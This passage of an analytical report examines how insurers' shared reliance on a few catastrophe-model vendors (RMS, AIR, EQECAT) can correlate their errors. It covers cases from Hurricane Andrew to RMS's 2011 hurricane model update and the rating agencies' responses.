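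Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) named this habit in the white paper *Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance*. Their clearest financial example is the bank JPMorgan, which in 2012 was introducing a new risk calculation that managers expected to give a lower figure. A spreadsheet formula mistakenly halved the volatility, which lowered the figure, and the mistake contributed to losses of billions of dollars. Beckstead and colleagues suspect that the pressure for a low result helped the error go unnoticed.

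The evidence is thinner for insurers. The white paper says that nobody has measured how much accuracy they lose this way, but that the loss could be substantial. *Calculating risk*, a later article by MS Amlin, the insurer that sponsored the work, explains how confirmation bias could affect underwriters but also gives no measurements.

Biased checking matters more to a whole market if insurers all find the same results surprising. Consultants publish surveys of what insurers assume about extreme losses, and according to the white paper, these are enough to persuade a modeller to adopt similar assumptions. Supervisors may add to the pressure if they examine unusual internal models more closely than familiar ones. An error that brings a company closer to its peers then has a good chance of going uncorrected at each of them.

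### Judging a risk without the software

An underwriter could in principle notice that an estimate looks wrong, but that takes experience, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much of it. Over a 30-year career, an underwriter has only a 26% chance of seeing at least one 1-in-100-year storm on a particular coast.

The white paper compares underwriters to airline pilots, an idea it takes from *The autopilot problem* (Armstrong, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014). Pilots who learned to fly before automation can fall back on old skills, but those who trained with it may never have acquired them. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disengaged over the Atlantic, and the crew failed to work out what was wrong before the aircraft hit the sea. The white paper describes a similar danger when a chief underwriting officer stops waiting for a quarterly report in which an actuary explains the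 weaknesses of the figures, and starts making strategic decisions from numbers available on demand.

Psychologists have good evidence that people need frequent feedback to become expert. This makes it plausible that underwriters have lost skill because of catastrophe models, though the support for that is mainly what people in the industry say. Richard Trubshaw, an underwriter at Lloyd's of London, told investors in 2007 that some practitioners "simply abdicate responsibility to these models".

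Trubshaw's syndicate still made independent estimates. According to Leonard, it estimated that a category 5 hurricane at Houston would cost $93 billion, close to the $96 billion in Lloyd's disaster scenario. One of the largest vendors estimated $42 billion and expected such a storm only once in 500 years. No such storm occurred to test the figures, so it is unclear which estimate was right. But an underwriter who had only the vendor's estimate would not have known that others were more than twice as high.

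### What the software replaced

Insurers made the same errors even before they used the same vendor. When companies on the same coast priced from past claims, a storm missing from one company's records was usually missing from its neighbours' too. Their errors were probably as correlated as those of insurers with a single vendor, and larger. If the old method left them with half the capital they needed and the vendor's model leaves them with 70%, their yearly chance of failing together falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 98, again with a = 2.

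The white paper calls the benefits of modelling "undeniable". Insurers can use models to price contracts, compare risks as different as hurricanes and life insurance, and test a change to their portfolio before making it. The paper credits modelling with lowering the cost of capital and making insurance more affordable, but gives no figures.

RMS points to an earlier failure at Lloyd's, where syndicates had been buying reinsurance from one another without testing the effect of a large loss. When the Piper Alpha oil platform was destroyed, a $900 million loss passed round the market more than 16 times and produced $15 billion of payouts. This contagion spread through reinsurance contracts, without any vendor's software. RMS concedes that the use of insurance models creates some systemic risk but considers it less pervasive than in banking. As a vendor, RMS has an interest in that conclusion,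 but its comparison with the earlier failure is fair.

How much safer a better estimate makes insurers also depends on how they use it. An insurer that adds only 5.4%, Bermuda's average loading in 2016, to an estimate that is 30% too low has a 1-in-109 chance of failing each year. An insurer whose estimate is 50% too low has a 1-in-200 chance if it distrusts the estimate enough to hold twice that amount.

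## Losses the catastrophe models missed

Nobody has traced a wave of insurer insolvencies to a shared catastrophe model. The best-known wave followed Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when few insurers used such models. Later disasters exposed gaps in the vendors' models, and one change to modeled hurricane rates helped push up insurance prices along much of the US coast, but nearly all insurers survived.

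Vendor concentration contributes to only some missed losses. When one vendor makes a mistake that its rivals avoid, the damage grows with that vendor's market share. Switching vendors doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. Some disasters are also so hard to predict that nobody could have estimated their frequency well with any software.

### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries counts nine insolvencies, but Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reports that official sources give at least 11. It also reports that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, counts at least 16 failures in 1992 and 1993. PropertyCasualty360's *Lawmakers must be careful in managing hurricane risk* (2007) reports that the failed companies left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million. Those claims equal about 3% of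 the insured loss.

These insurers made much the same mistake without sharing a vendor. The region's previous major windstorm, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, cost about $3 billion in 1992 dollars, according to Keykhah's *Global hazards catastrophic risk*. An insurer prepared for a second Betsy was ready for about a fifth of Andrew's cost. The population density of the southeast Atlantic coast also rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990.

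Better information was available before Hurricane Andrew. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, say that its catalogue already contained Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion. Three months after the storm, AIR's founder, Karen Clark (1992), wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew "was not the 'Big One'" and should not have surprised any insurer. AIR had a product to sell, but the size of the worst storms in its catalogue supports her point. AIR's estimate in the hours after landfall was also only 16% below the final figure.

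Insurers made correlated errors about Hurricane Andrew even though they were not relying on shared software. More of them would probably have survived if they had all licensed AIR's catastrophe model and believed its loss estimates.

### Hurricane Katrina

By 2004 most large insurers used catastrophe models, and the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons tested them. Clark (2009), who had by then left AIR, put the insured losses from the two seasons at more than $80 billion. Katrina alone accounted for about $40 billion. Yet only three insurers became insolvent after the two seasons, none of them because of Katrina. All three were in Florida, and Churney and Ma describe them as very small.

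Catastrophe models missed a good deal of the loss from Hurricane Katrina, which broke the levees that protect New Orleans and left much of the city under water for weeks. Models of the time calculated hurricane damage mainly from wind, with some allowance for the sea water that a storm pushes ashore. They largely left out the losses that follow when flood defences fail and a city empties. Standard US home policies exclude flooding, which spared insurers part of the cost, but many commercial policies cover it.

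A very large disaster also raises the cost of repairs. Builders charge more when thousands of owners want them at once, and damp buildings deteriorate further before they are repaired. After Katrina, Robert Muir-Wood of RMS coined the term "post-event loss amplification" for such effects. They can raise claims by a larger percentage than repair costs, because the deductible stays fixed. Take a house with $40,000 of damage and an $8,000 deductible. If building costs rise by 25%, the repair costs $50,000 and the claim goes from $32,000 to $42,000, an increase of 31%.

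The vendors all appear to have left out levee failure and loss amplification, so a second catastrophe model would have given an insurer little protection. Both risks were knowable at the time. Engineers had warned before 2005 that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans.

### Hurricane rates for the next five years

RMS added amplification to its hurricane software in 2006. A change to the storm rates in the same release caused far more argument.

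In October 2005, about six weeks after Katrina, RMS brought four scientists together in a Bermuda hotel. According to *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, RMS asked them how many hurricanes would form between 2006 and 2010, how many would reach land, how many would affect the Caribbean and how long the trend would last. The scientists gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. Its rate for major hurricanes (category 3 or higher) striking the United States rose from 0.63 a year to 0.90.

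One of the four, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, later said, "We were just winging it." He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested activity would shift towards the Carolinas, but by his account the facilitator said there was no time. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

The new rates raised modelled average annual losses in Florida, the Gulf and the Southeast by about 40%, or close to 50% once RMS allowed for the larger share of major hurricanes. Clark puts the national increase at 40%. RMS recommended the rates for all standard uses by insurers, reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators, and called this a "clear, unambiguous position" in Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006).

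The other two vendors also released near-term rates in 2006. EQECAT's raised countrywide losses by 35% to 37% and AIR's by 40%, though AIR told clients that its long-term catalogue was more credible. Elsner and Kerry Emanuel of MIT, two of the four scientists in the Bermuda hotel, also reviewed AIR's work, according to Verisk's *White Paper Cautions Against Over-reliance on Near-term View of Hurricane Risk*. An insurer that checked RMS's rates against AIR's was therefore relying partly on the same scientists for both.

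Insurers and reinsurers acted before RMS released the software in May 2006. At least six reinsurers were using the new figures in their prices by January. The rating agency AM Best adopted the rates in December 2005, and Standard & Poor's changed its criteria in 2006, which put pressure on companies that disagreed. St. John reports that Allstate raised its estimated hurricane losses by 41%. State Farm raised its estimate of potential losses by $1.5 billion, bought more reinsurance and raised its Florida prices by 47%.

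Two consumer groups accused RMS of colluding with insurers to raise prices. *RMS Defends 'Near Term' Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (Claims Journal, 2007) reports that RMS denied this and cited wide agreement among researchers that hurricane activity had increased since 1995 and would stay high for at least another ten years. Reviewers for Florida's commission on hurricane models drafted objections to how RMS had chosen its four scientists, and RMS withdrew the five-year version in May 2007. The insurance industry's chief economist blamed the withdrawal on a hostile climate in the state, according to *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (Claims Journal, 2007).

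RMS also changed how it consulted experts. In October 2006 it showed seven scientists a range of statistical models, and they largely confirmed the first forecast, according to *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (Claims Journal, 2006). In 2008 it gave each of seven scientists 30 counters to distribute among 39 models. Roger Pielke, who took part, then distributed the counters with a random number generator and got nearly the same result. *82 billion prediction* (Pielke, 2010) concludes that a group of monkeys would have done as well. If most of the available models forecast more hurricanes than usual, almost any average of them will too.

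The 2008 panel lowered the rate for major hurricanes from 0.9 to 0.8. This cut the rate by 11% and cut the amount by which it exceeded the long-term average by more than a third. But a broker told St. John that many underwriters ignored the new figure, although they had quickly adopted the rates when they went up.

### How the forecast turned out

Clark checked the near-term rates after three of the five seasons. The vendors had not published their predicted numbers of storms, so she applied each vendor's percentage increase in losses to the long-term averages. The first two rows of the table are therefore approximate, because part of the increase came from stronger storms.

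| 2006–2008 | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricanes | 17.7 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 19 |
| Hurricanes striking the US | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| US insured losses | $30.0bn | $37.2bn | $40.8bn | $42.0bn | $13.3bn |

All three vendors' figures were too high in every row. The long-term average was slightly too low for the number of Atlantic hurricanes, but too high for US landfalls and losses. Over the full five years, the near-term rates implied losses of $60 billion to $70 billion, while actual losses were $15.2 billion, according to StrategicRisk's *Models can't accurately predict hurricane losses, finds Karen Clark research*. The long-term average of $10 billion a year would have implied $50 billion.

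No major hurricane struck the United States in those five years. If such storms arrive independently at RMS's rate of 0.90 a year, the chance of that is

e^(−0.90 × 5) = 0.011, or about 1%.

At the long-term rate of 0.63 it is

e^(−0.63 × 5) = 0.043, or about 4%.

The lull was about four times as likely under the long-term rate as under RMS's forecast. This is evidence against the forecast, but it isn't conclusive, because five years that quiet were unlikely at either rate.

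RMS told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that critics had misread its product, because the rates were an average over many five-year periods and did not predict the number of landfalls in any one of them. EQECAT pointed out how much the comparison between losses and estimates depends on the starting year. Hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010. The vendors' estimates were around $12 billion to $13 billion.

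Both replies are statistically fair. They also mean that an insurer can't tell whether a five-year rate is accurate during the five years it is in use. Pielke argued in 2009 that distinguishing skill from luck in such forecasts would take decades.

US hurricane landfalls stayed below average well beyond 2010. AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* counts an average of 0.89 a year from 2006 to 2014, against a long-term average of 1.7, and calls the near-term rates an overreaction. By then AIR had replaced its own forecast with a catalogue based on all past years with a warm Atlantic. RMS replied in InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling* that its method had beaten the long-term average when tested on every five-year period in the previous 50 years. But RMS also uses past seasons to weight its 13 statistical models, so this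 test may overstate the method's accuracy.

The 2017 hurricane season was a better test, and this time the forecast was too low. That February, RMS (2017) announced that its five-year rate had fallen below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1% for all hurricanes and 6% for major ones. Modelled average annual losses in the United States fell 16% from the previous five-year forecast. The season was one of the costliest on record. RMS raised the rates again in every North Atlantic region for 2021 to 2025 (Waters, 2021, *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*). Five hurricanes struck the United States in 2024 and none did in 2025.

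Better five-year forecasts may be possible. Lockwood, Dunstone and colleagues (2023), in *A Decadal Climate Service for Insurance*, used climate models that start from the current state of the ocean and atmosphere, an approach they believe insurers had not tried. Their forecast for 2020 to 2024 gave a 95% chance of above-average hurricane activity and damage. Its central estimate was $240 billion of US damage, and actual damage reached $260 billion in the first four years, according to *Impressive accuracy in multi-year Met Office hurricane predictions*, from the ocean-observing network GOOS. Lockwood and colleagues caution that the temperature index behind the forecasts had recently become harder to predict.

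The 2006 error arose mostly because no vendor could have known then what the next five years would bring. RMS's own mistake was to recommend a very uncertain forecast for nearly every purpose. The same mistake would have had much less effect if a company with a smaller market share had made it.

The error made the risk look larger, so it didn't leave insurers short of capital. Instead, their customers paid higher prices, and hundreds of thousands of Florida homeowners had to find new insurers as national companies withdrew. St. John accepts that prices would have risen after Katrina anyway. This is the clearest case of many insurers changing their estimates together because one vendor changed its own.

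The share of large Bermuda insurers that use near-term rates has since risen, from 64.6% in 2020 to 73.9% in 2024, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority. The 2024 percentages fit 46 respondents, of whom 34 used near-term rates and 27 had a licence for RMS. At least seven must therefore have taken their near-term rates from another source, such as AIR's warm-ocean catalogue or an adjustment of their own.

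### The Thai floods of 2011

In 2011, floods covered industrial estates north of Bangkok, where factories made car parts and a large share of the world's hard drives. The *2025 catastrophe review* from Moody's RMS gives the economic loss reported at the time as $45 billion. In the decade before the review, floods in Southeast Asia cost at most $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

The vendors' catastrophe models largely left out both the flooding and the disruption that followed. Suppose a Japanese carmaker insures itself against lost production when a supplier has to close. Its insurer has the addresses of the carmaker's own plants and can run them through an earthquake model, but its data doesn't include the supplier in Thailand. Even a perfect model of Thai floods would then show no loss, and the insurer could be missing the same supplier data for a dozen other manufacturers it covers.

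The vendors' models all omitted flooding in Thailand, and gaps in the insurers' own records made the problem worse. The risk was known, because the rivers around Bangkok have a long history of flooding. Thailand was probably a low priority for the vendors because few of their customers had asked about it.

Vendor concentration may have contributed to the missed losses, since a market with more vendors might have had one that specialised in Asian floods. But insurers would still have needed a reason to buy its model. The industry survived the losses from Thailand and from the 2011 earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand, and Churney and Ma wrote a year later that it seemed to have come through intact.

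### Wildfires and thunderstorms

The Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 killed 30 people and destroyed more than 18,000 structures. Moody's RMS estimated the insured loss from the two largest fires at $20 billion to $30 billion. Estimates of the total economic cost ranged from $250 billion to $275 billion, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Bermuda Reinsurers Expect to Pay a Significant Portion of the California Wildfire Losses* (2025).

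Moody's says that its inspections after the fires validated the assumptions in its wildfire software. Inspections can test the damage part of a catastrophe model, for example whether fire-resistant buildings slowed the flames. They provide little evidence about whether the vendor correctly estimated the yearly chance of such a fire, which insurers need to set prices and capital. Moody's also found that smoke had made many unburned homes uninhabitable, a kind of damage it says is often overlooked.

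Some of the trouble in California came from regulation rather than the software. Where regulators had kept catastrophe models' estimates out of prices, an insurer could know about a risk and still be unable to charge for it. Moody's describes the state's recent approval of the models for setting prices as a turning point that will let insurers price the risk more accurately.

Thunderstorms, with their hail and tornadoes, cost US insurers more than $45 billion in each of the three years to 2025, yet the largest outbreak of 2025 cost only $8 billion to $10 billion. If a vendor underestimates these losses, insurers lose money every year and soon notice, so they can raise their prices or loadings long before the error threatens their capital. They would get no such warning of a mistake about category 5 hurricanes. Bermuda's insurers have been raising their loadings since 2020, partly because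 of smaller perils such as thunderstorms.

It is hard to say how much the vendors have underestimated recent losses. In 2024 Verisk, AIR's parent, estimated that insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide would average $151 billion a year over the next five years. The previous five years had averaged $106 billion, as PropertyCasualty360 reported in *Insurers* (2024). By those figures, the models' overall estimate was not too low. But rare disasters raise the average, so losses should fall below it in most years, and an estimate for thunderstorms could be too low even when the total looks high enough.

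If the models underestimated these perils, the vendors seem to have shared the error. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Bermuda Insurance Property and Casualty Market Catastrophe Risk and Stress Testing Analysis* (2025) found that catastrophe losses in 2024 stayed within the range that insurers had expected and priced for, so any underestimate did little harm in Bermuda that year.

### Failures since Andrew

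Florida's insurance market has remained unusually volatile since 1992. *The 30th anniversary of hurricane Andrew*, a study of how state insurance markets changed over three decades, gives population growth, fraudulent claims and the cost of litigation as the most likely causes. All three can hurt an insurer whichever model vendor it uses.

Bermuda's supervisor also tests whether its insurers could survive a disaster worse than any they have seen. In the 2024 exercise, each insurer calculated its own worst case, and on average they kept 64% of their capital. That result is reassuring, but it depends partly on the vendors, because the insurers estimated their losses with either vendors' catastrophe models or their own. A damage curve that is too low would understate the losses from the disaster and make the test less severe.

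The absence of a mass failure is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a vendor's error has left many insurers with 70% of the capital they need, which in the earlier example raised the yearly chance of their failing together from 1 in 200 to 1 in 98. The chance of getting through 30 years without such a failure is

0.995^30 = 0.86 with enough capital, and

(97/98)^30 = 0.74 with the error.

Thirty years without a mass failure are therefore nearly as likely with the error as without it, but they do make a much larger error implausible. If shared mistakes created a 10% chance of mass failure every year, insurers would have had only a 4% chance of going thirty years without one.

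## The 2011 hurricane model update and the rating agencies

On 28 February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. The update raised many insurers' estimated losses by 20% to 100% for the same policies. In response, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) reviewed 16 catastrophe bonds and downgraded 11. RMS had caused a similar jump in 2006 by raising its estimates of how often hurricanes occur, but this time it had also rebuilt how the model calculated wind, flooding and damage.

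### Why losses rose inland

A hurricane weakens after it leaves the warm sea, and how fast it weakens determines how strong the wind is in towns far from the coast. *Why RMS Revised Its Hurricane Model* (Muir-Wood, 2011) explains that wind records from before 1990 were too coarse to show this well, so RMS used weather-prediction software to simulate hurricanes coming ashore. *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update* (Kistler, 2011) reports that this gave RMS about 40 times as many storms to study as the historical record. The simulations showed how a storm's decay depends on its size, its speed and the land it crosses, from the Everglades to the dry plains of Texas. In the new version of the model, many storms stayed strong further inland.

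Hurricane Ike, which struck Texas in 2008, had already suggested that the old estimates were too low. RMS collected data on more than $2 billion of claims from the storm. Many came from the county around Houston, where winds of only 60 to 90 miles per hour had torn off roofs that should have held, according to engineering principles and building codes. Some insurers had also undervalued apartment buildings by 40% to 50% in their records, which lowers the estimated loss even if the wind speed and damage curve are right.

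RMS also changed how it calculated storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Earlier versions based the surge on the storm's strength at landfall. Katrina was a category 3 hurricane when it reached land, but its surge was typical of a category 5 because the water had built up while the storm was stronger. Version 11 simulated the surge over the storm's whole life.

*Monthly Weather Review* published RMS's method for inland winds in 2010, so other scientists could examine that part of the model. The new damage curves are harder for outsiders to judge. RMS used Ike's claims to draw them, so a good match with Ike is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next storm.

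The update's effect on estimated losses varied widely. Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) put the usual increase at 20% to 100%, with larger increases for some insurers whose policies were concentrated in one area. Inland and commercial property generally had the largest increases, and some estimates for Texas doubled. One reinsurance broker told PropertyCasualty360 that the update "makes Ohio a coastal state". Coastal property had the smallest increases, and in some places its estimated losses fell.

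### How a 50% increase changes the odds

For the industry as a whole, the 1-in-100 loss rose by about half. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues*, a set of slides for actuaries, points out that the old 1-in-100 figure also became 150% more likely, or 2.5 times as likely as before. If all large losses follow the power law used earlier, and version 11 raised each of them by 50%, the two figures give the exponent:

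1.5^a = 2.5, so a = ln 2.5 / ln 1.5 = 2.26, or about 2.3.

Under the updated model, an insurer with enough reinsurance for the old 1-in-100 loss had a 1-in-40 chance each year of needing more. Its managers could tell the board that the worst storms would cost 50% more or that they would come 2.5 times as often. Both statements describe the same change in the loss curve, though the second sounds much worse.

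This also explains why the update affected catastrophe bonds more than it affected total losses. Investors in a bond lose money when losses pass a fixed amount, so their risk depends on how likely losses are to pass it. Standard & Poor's reported in *Global Reinsurance Highlights* (2011) that the expected losses on bonds RMS had modelled rose by 90% on average.

### Sixteen bonds under review

RMS had warned its customers well in advance. It began describing the new methods in spring 2010, gave figures for wind losses in November and started talking to rating agencies that month. Guy Carpenter (2011) reported in January that many reinsurers had already reconsidered their prices based on RMS's guidance.

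On 18 April, seven weeks after the release, S&P put 17 bonds that covered US hurricanes on watch for a possible downgrade. It expected most changes to be one to three notches on its rating scale, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (2011). A day later, S&P removed one bond from the watch list because RMS had not modelled it, Insurance Journal's *CORRECTION* (2011) reported.

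S&P downgraded six of the remaining 16 bonds on 11 July. The six totalled $470mn, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *S&P downgrades $470mn RMS-modelled bonds*. Artemis' *S&P downgrades five more catastrophe bonds on hurricane model update* reports five more downgrades at the end of the month. S&P rates each class of notes separately, so only six issuers accounted for all 16 bonds.

| Issuer | Bonds reviewed | Bonds downgraded | Largest cut |
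|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis Re | 4 | 3 | One notch |
| Lodestone Re | 4 | 3 | One notch |
| Montana Re | 3 | 3 | Two notches |
| Longpoint Re II | 2 | 0 | None |
| Calabash Re III | 2 | 1 | One notch |
| Foundation Re III | 1 | 1 | One notch |

For the first ten bonds, S&P obtained estimates from AIR as well as RMS, and it told Insurance Journal that it had based its decisions on both vendors' results. It didn't publish the weight it gave to each. For two of the last six bonds, it had no new results from RMS, so it estimated the change itself.

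AIR's figures probably limited the downgrades. *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) puts RMS's new estimates of expected loss at about twice those of the other vendors, yet no bond fell by the three notches that S&P had thought possible. Without the weights, nobody outside S&P can tell how much difference AIR's figures made.

Nakada, who worked for RMS, also pointed out that S&P had asked AIR for a second opinion on RMS's bonds but had not asked RMS about AIR's. Two bonds with identical risks could therefore receive different ratings because their issuers had hired different vendors. If S&P had averaged both vendors' estimates for every bond, it would have treated the two bonds alike, but it might have had to downgrade some of AIR's bonds too.

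In May 2011, S&P downgraded one bond because AIR had updated its modelling software. Insurance Journal's *S&P Lowers Ratings on Residential Re’s Notes to ‘B+’* (2011) reports that S&P cut the notes by one notch because version 12.5 gave a higher chance of loss than version 10.5, which AIR had used to model them.

### Who bears the cost of a new version

The parties to a multi-year catastrophe bond usually adjust its terms each year because the insurer's policies change. They need loss estimates to do this, and many contracts require them to use the version of the software used when the bond was issued. A third party holds a copy of that version in escrow for the life of the bond.

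Suppose a bond starts to cover an insurer's hurricane losses at $500 million. The old version of the model gives a 1% yearly chance of losses that large, and the new version gives 2%. If the contract uses the escrowed old version, the threshold stays at $500 million. If the new version is right, investors then bear twice the risk they agreed to for the same interest.

Other contracts require the latest version. The annual adjustment then raises the threshold until the new version gives a 1% chance. With an exponent of 2.26, that happens at about $680 million, so the insurer has to bear the extra $180 million or buy other cover for it. Montana Re's class C notes had such a clause. S&P cut their rating by two notches in July but expected to restore it at the next adjustment if no disaster struck first.

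Escrow prevents a vendor from changing a bond's terms by releasing new software, but it also means the parties may keep using estimates that the vendor no longer believes.

S&P had decided in 2006 not to tie its ratings to the escrowed version. All three vendors had just released near-term hurricane rates, and Claims Journal reported that S&P would use the most conservative view a vendor offered. After a significant model revision, S&P would ask the insurer to rerun its policies on the current version, for the rating only. If the insurer would not or could not, S&P would make its own conservative estimate. It expected to cut most of the affected bonds by one or two notches. Insurance Insider's undated report *S&P downgrade glut of cat bonds* probably describes the result, with 11 downgrades and eight ratings left unchanged.

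A bond's rating can also fall when neither the risk nor the software has changed. S&P cut six bonds in July 2009 after revising its own criteria, and its analyst told PropertyCasualty360 (2009) that the risks had not changed.

### How A.M. Best treated insurers

A.M. Best, which concentrates on insurance companies, took longer to act. Its analyst Thomas Mount said in March 2011 that a revision could have a big effect on an insurer that relied on one catastrophe model, but that the agency did not intend to downgrade companies automatically. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Ratings Could Suffer for Single Model Users, A.M. Best Analyst Says* (2011), an insurer could respond by buying more reinsurance or planning to reduce its exposure. A.M. Best would scale up the old estimate if the insurer had not yet run the new version.

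By late May, A.M. Best (2011) had not changed any company's rating solely because of version 11. It had given some insurers a negative outlook, a warning of a possible downgrade, but these companies had also been losing capital for several years.

Much of the difference between the two agencies came from what they were rating. Insurers can reduce their risk by buying reinsurance or stopping policy sales in Texas, but a bond's risk can't be reduced this way, so a higher chance of loss directly affects its rating. S&P also gave insurers a reasonable period to study version 11 before it expected them to adopt it. A.M. Best downgraded one catastrophe bond.

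Neither agency let insurers ignore the update indefinitely. S&P said it would mark down a company that rejected a new model version merely because the results were too high, unless the company could justify its view. It also criticised "slavish adherence" to catastrophe models. An insurer could therefore disagree with RMS, but it needed staff who could explain why, and smaller insurers often have few of them.

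Using a second vendor also helped insurers, because A.M. Best normally took a straight average of the results when an insurer used several catastrophe models. IA Magazine's *Model Mayhem* says that insurers generally try not to risk more than 20% of their capital on one disaster. If an insurer with $1 billion of capital had a loss estimate of $200 million from both RMS and AIR, and RMS's estimate rose to $300 million, the average would be $250 million, or 25% of capital, rather than the 30% implied by RMS alone.

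| Vendors used | New estimate | Share of capital | Extra reinsurance needed to return to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS only | $300 million | 30% | $100 million |
| RMS and AIR, averaged | $250 million | 25% | $50 million |
| AIR only | $200 million | 20% | None |

Averaging the two vendors' models halves the jump in the loss estimate, which helps an insurer that would otherwise have to buy reinsurance at the same time as all its competitors, but it doesn't make the estimate right. If RMS's new figure is correct, the insurer that averages still underestimates the loss by 17%, and the one that uses only AIR doesn't know its estimate is too low.

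A smaller share of RMS's large customers in Bermuda have a second vendor now than in 2011, so a similar revision would have its full effect on a larger share of them.

### What insurers objected to

Michael Kerner, who ran part of Zurich's North American business, complained to Insurance Journal that "nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed." He called S&P's decision to put the bonds on watch "a silly thing" because the bonds covered the same property as before.

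Kerner was right about the property, but a rating is an opinion about the chance of loss, and new evidence can change that opinion even when the policies stay the same. The harder question for S&P was whether version 11 estimated the chance of loss more accurately than the previous version.

AIR's chief executive, Ming Lee, doubted RMS's update, though AIR stood to gain from such doubts. Lee told Insurance Journal that a robust catastrophe model should not change dramatically without very good explanations, and asked what "all this big fuss" was about. AIR had not changed its view of hurricane risk, and 20 of Florida's 25 largest home insurers used its software. Lee later said in PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Model Conversation* (2012) that the update had increased interest in AIR, and that clients objected less to the change than to RMS's failure to explain it well.

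RMS and AIR disagreed most about particular regions. Both offered hurricane rates for a warm Atlantic, and Liberty Mutual Reinsurance compared how far each company raised the number of major hurricanes above its long-term average. On Florida's east coast, RMS raised it by 61% and AIR by 13%. Insurers could not expect to learn for decades which figure was more accurate.

Lee also criticised the agencies for asking insurers for single figures such as the 1-in-100 loss, because this encourages managers to treat an uncertain estimate as a fact. The criticism is fair and applies to AIR's results as much as to RMS's. An insurer that looked at the whole range of plausible losses would have been less surprised when one vendor's estimate moved within that range.

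Some insurers could not easily switch. Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) reports that RMS's software was deeply embedded in some companies, which had built their monitoring and pricing on its output. Others used the new version but changed the settings they distrusted, especially the share of surge damage that insurers would end up paying under wind-only policies. RMS's Ryan Ogaard told PropertyCasualty360 that the company could not tone down its findings just because they were "hard to deal with". RMS did promise to open the "black box" and give customers more control over key assumptions.

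### Prices moved less than the estimates

The clearest effect was on the sale of new catastrophe bonds. S&P rated three deals worth $601 million in the second quarter of 2011, compared with nine worth $1.9 billion a year earlier, and considered version 11 a key reason for the drop. Nakada says insurers did not want to issue a bond modeled with software that was about to change, or to be the first to sell one modeled with the new version. Some hired another vendor, and many of RMS's customers issued nothing that season.

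Investors who already held hurricane bonds hardly reacted. Before the update, a bond typically paid a spread, the interest above a safe rate, of about

2 × expected loss + 5%.

A bond with an expected loss of 1% a year therefore paid 7%. Version 11 raised the expected loss to about 2%, and the old formula would then have given 9%. But bonds kept trading at their earlier prices, so the spread stayed near 7%, and the formula for RMS's new figures became roughly

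1 × expected loss + 5%.

Nakada concludes that investors trusted the software to rank bonds by risk but used something else, perhaps intuition or caution, to decide how much interest they needed. By this account, the old spreads already included a cushion for errors in the estimates. Investors may also have thought RMS was wrong. In either case, S&P's downgrades had little visible effect on prices, and Artemis complained that the market had reached its own conclusions long before S&P finished.

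Reinsurance prices fell by 6% to 10% in the first three months of 2011, according to Guy Carpenter, but between April and July reinsurers generally reported increases of 5% to 10%. An executive at Munich Re's American business attributed much of the rise in June and July to version 11. But earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand, floods in Australia and tornadoes in the United States had cost insurers about $60 billion in the first half of the year, so it is hard to separate the software's effect on prices from that of the disasters.

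Reinsurers had fully worked the new version into their prices by January 2012, but the larger jump that many people expected then did not happen. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, told PropertyCasualty360 that version 11 "wasn't the driving factor that many people thought it would be". Guy Carpenter found that prices depended more on how much cover reinsurers were willing to sell. S&P estimated that, after the disasters, 26 of the largest reinsurers still had $35 billion to $40 billion more capital than their ratings required. Reinsurers with that much spare capital compete for business regardless of the model's results.

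Reinsurers were also less exposed to a single vendor's changes than most insurers were. Many compared several catastrophe models and rarely used version 11 without adjusting it. Some had been adding a margin to RMS's old hurricane estimates because they thought them too low, and could reduce it when the estimates rose. For example, if a reinsurer had been adding 30% and dropped that margin, a 50% increase from RMS would raise its own estimate by only about 15%.

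Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's slides suggest that companies take one or two years to adopt a model version that raises their estimated losses, but immediately adopt one that lowers them. After Katrina, however, underwriters quickly adopted RMS's higher rates. A recent disaster makes higher estimates easier to believe and higher prices easier to charge, but by 2011 no major hurricane had struck the United States since 2005.

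### The agencies' own tests

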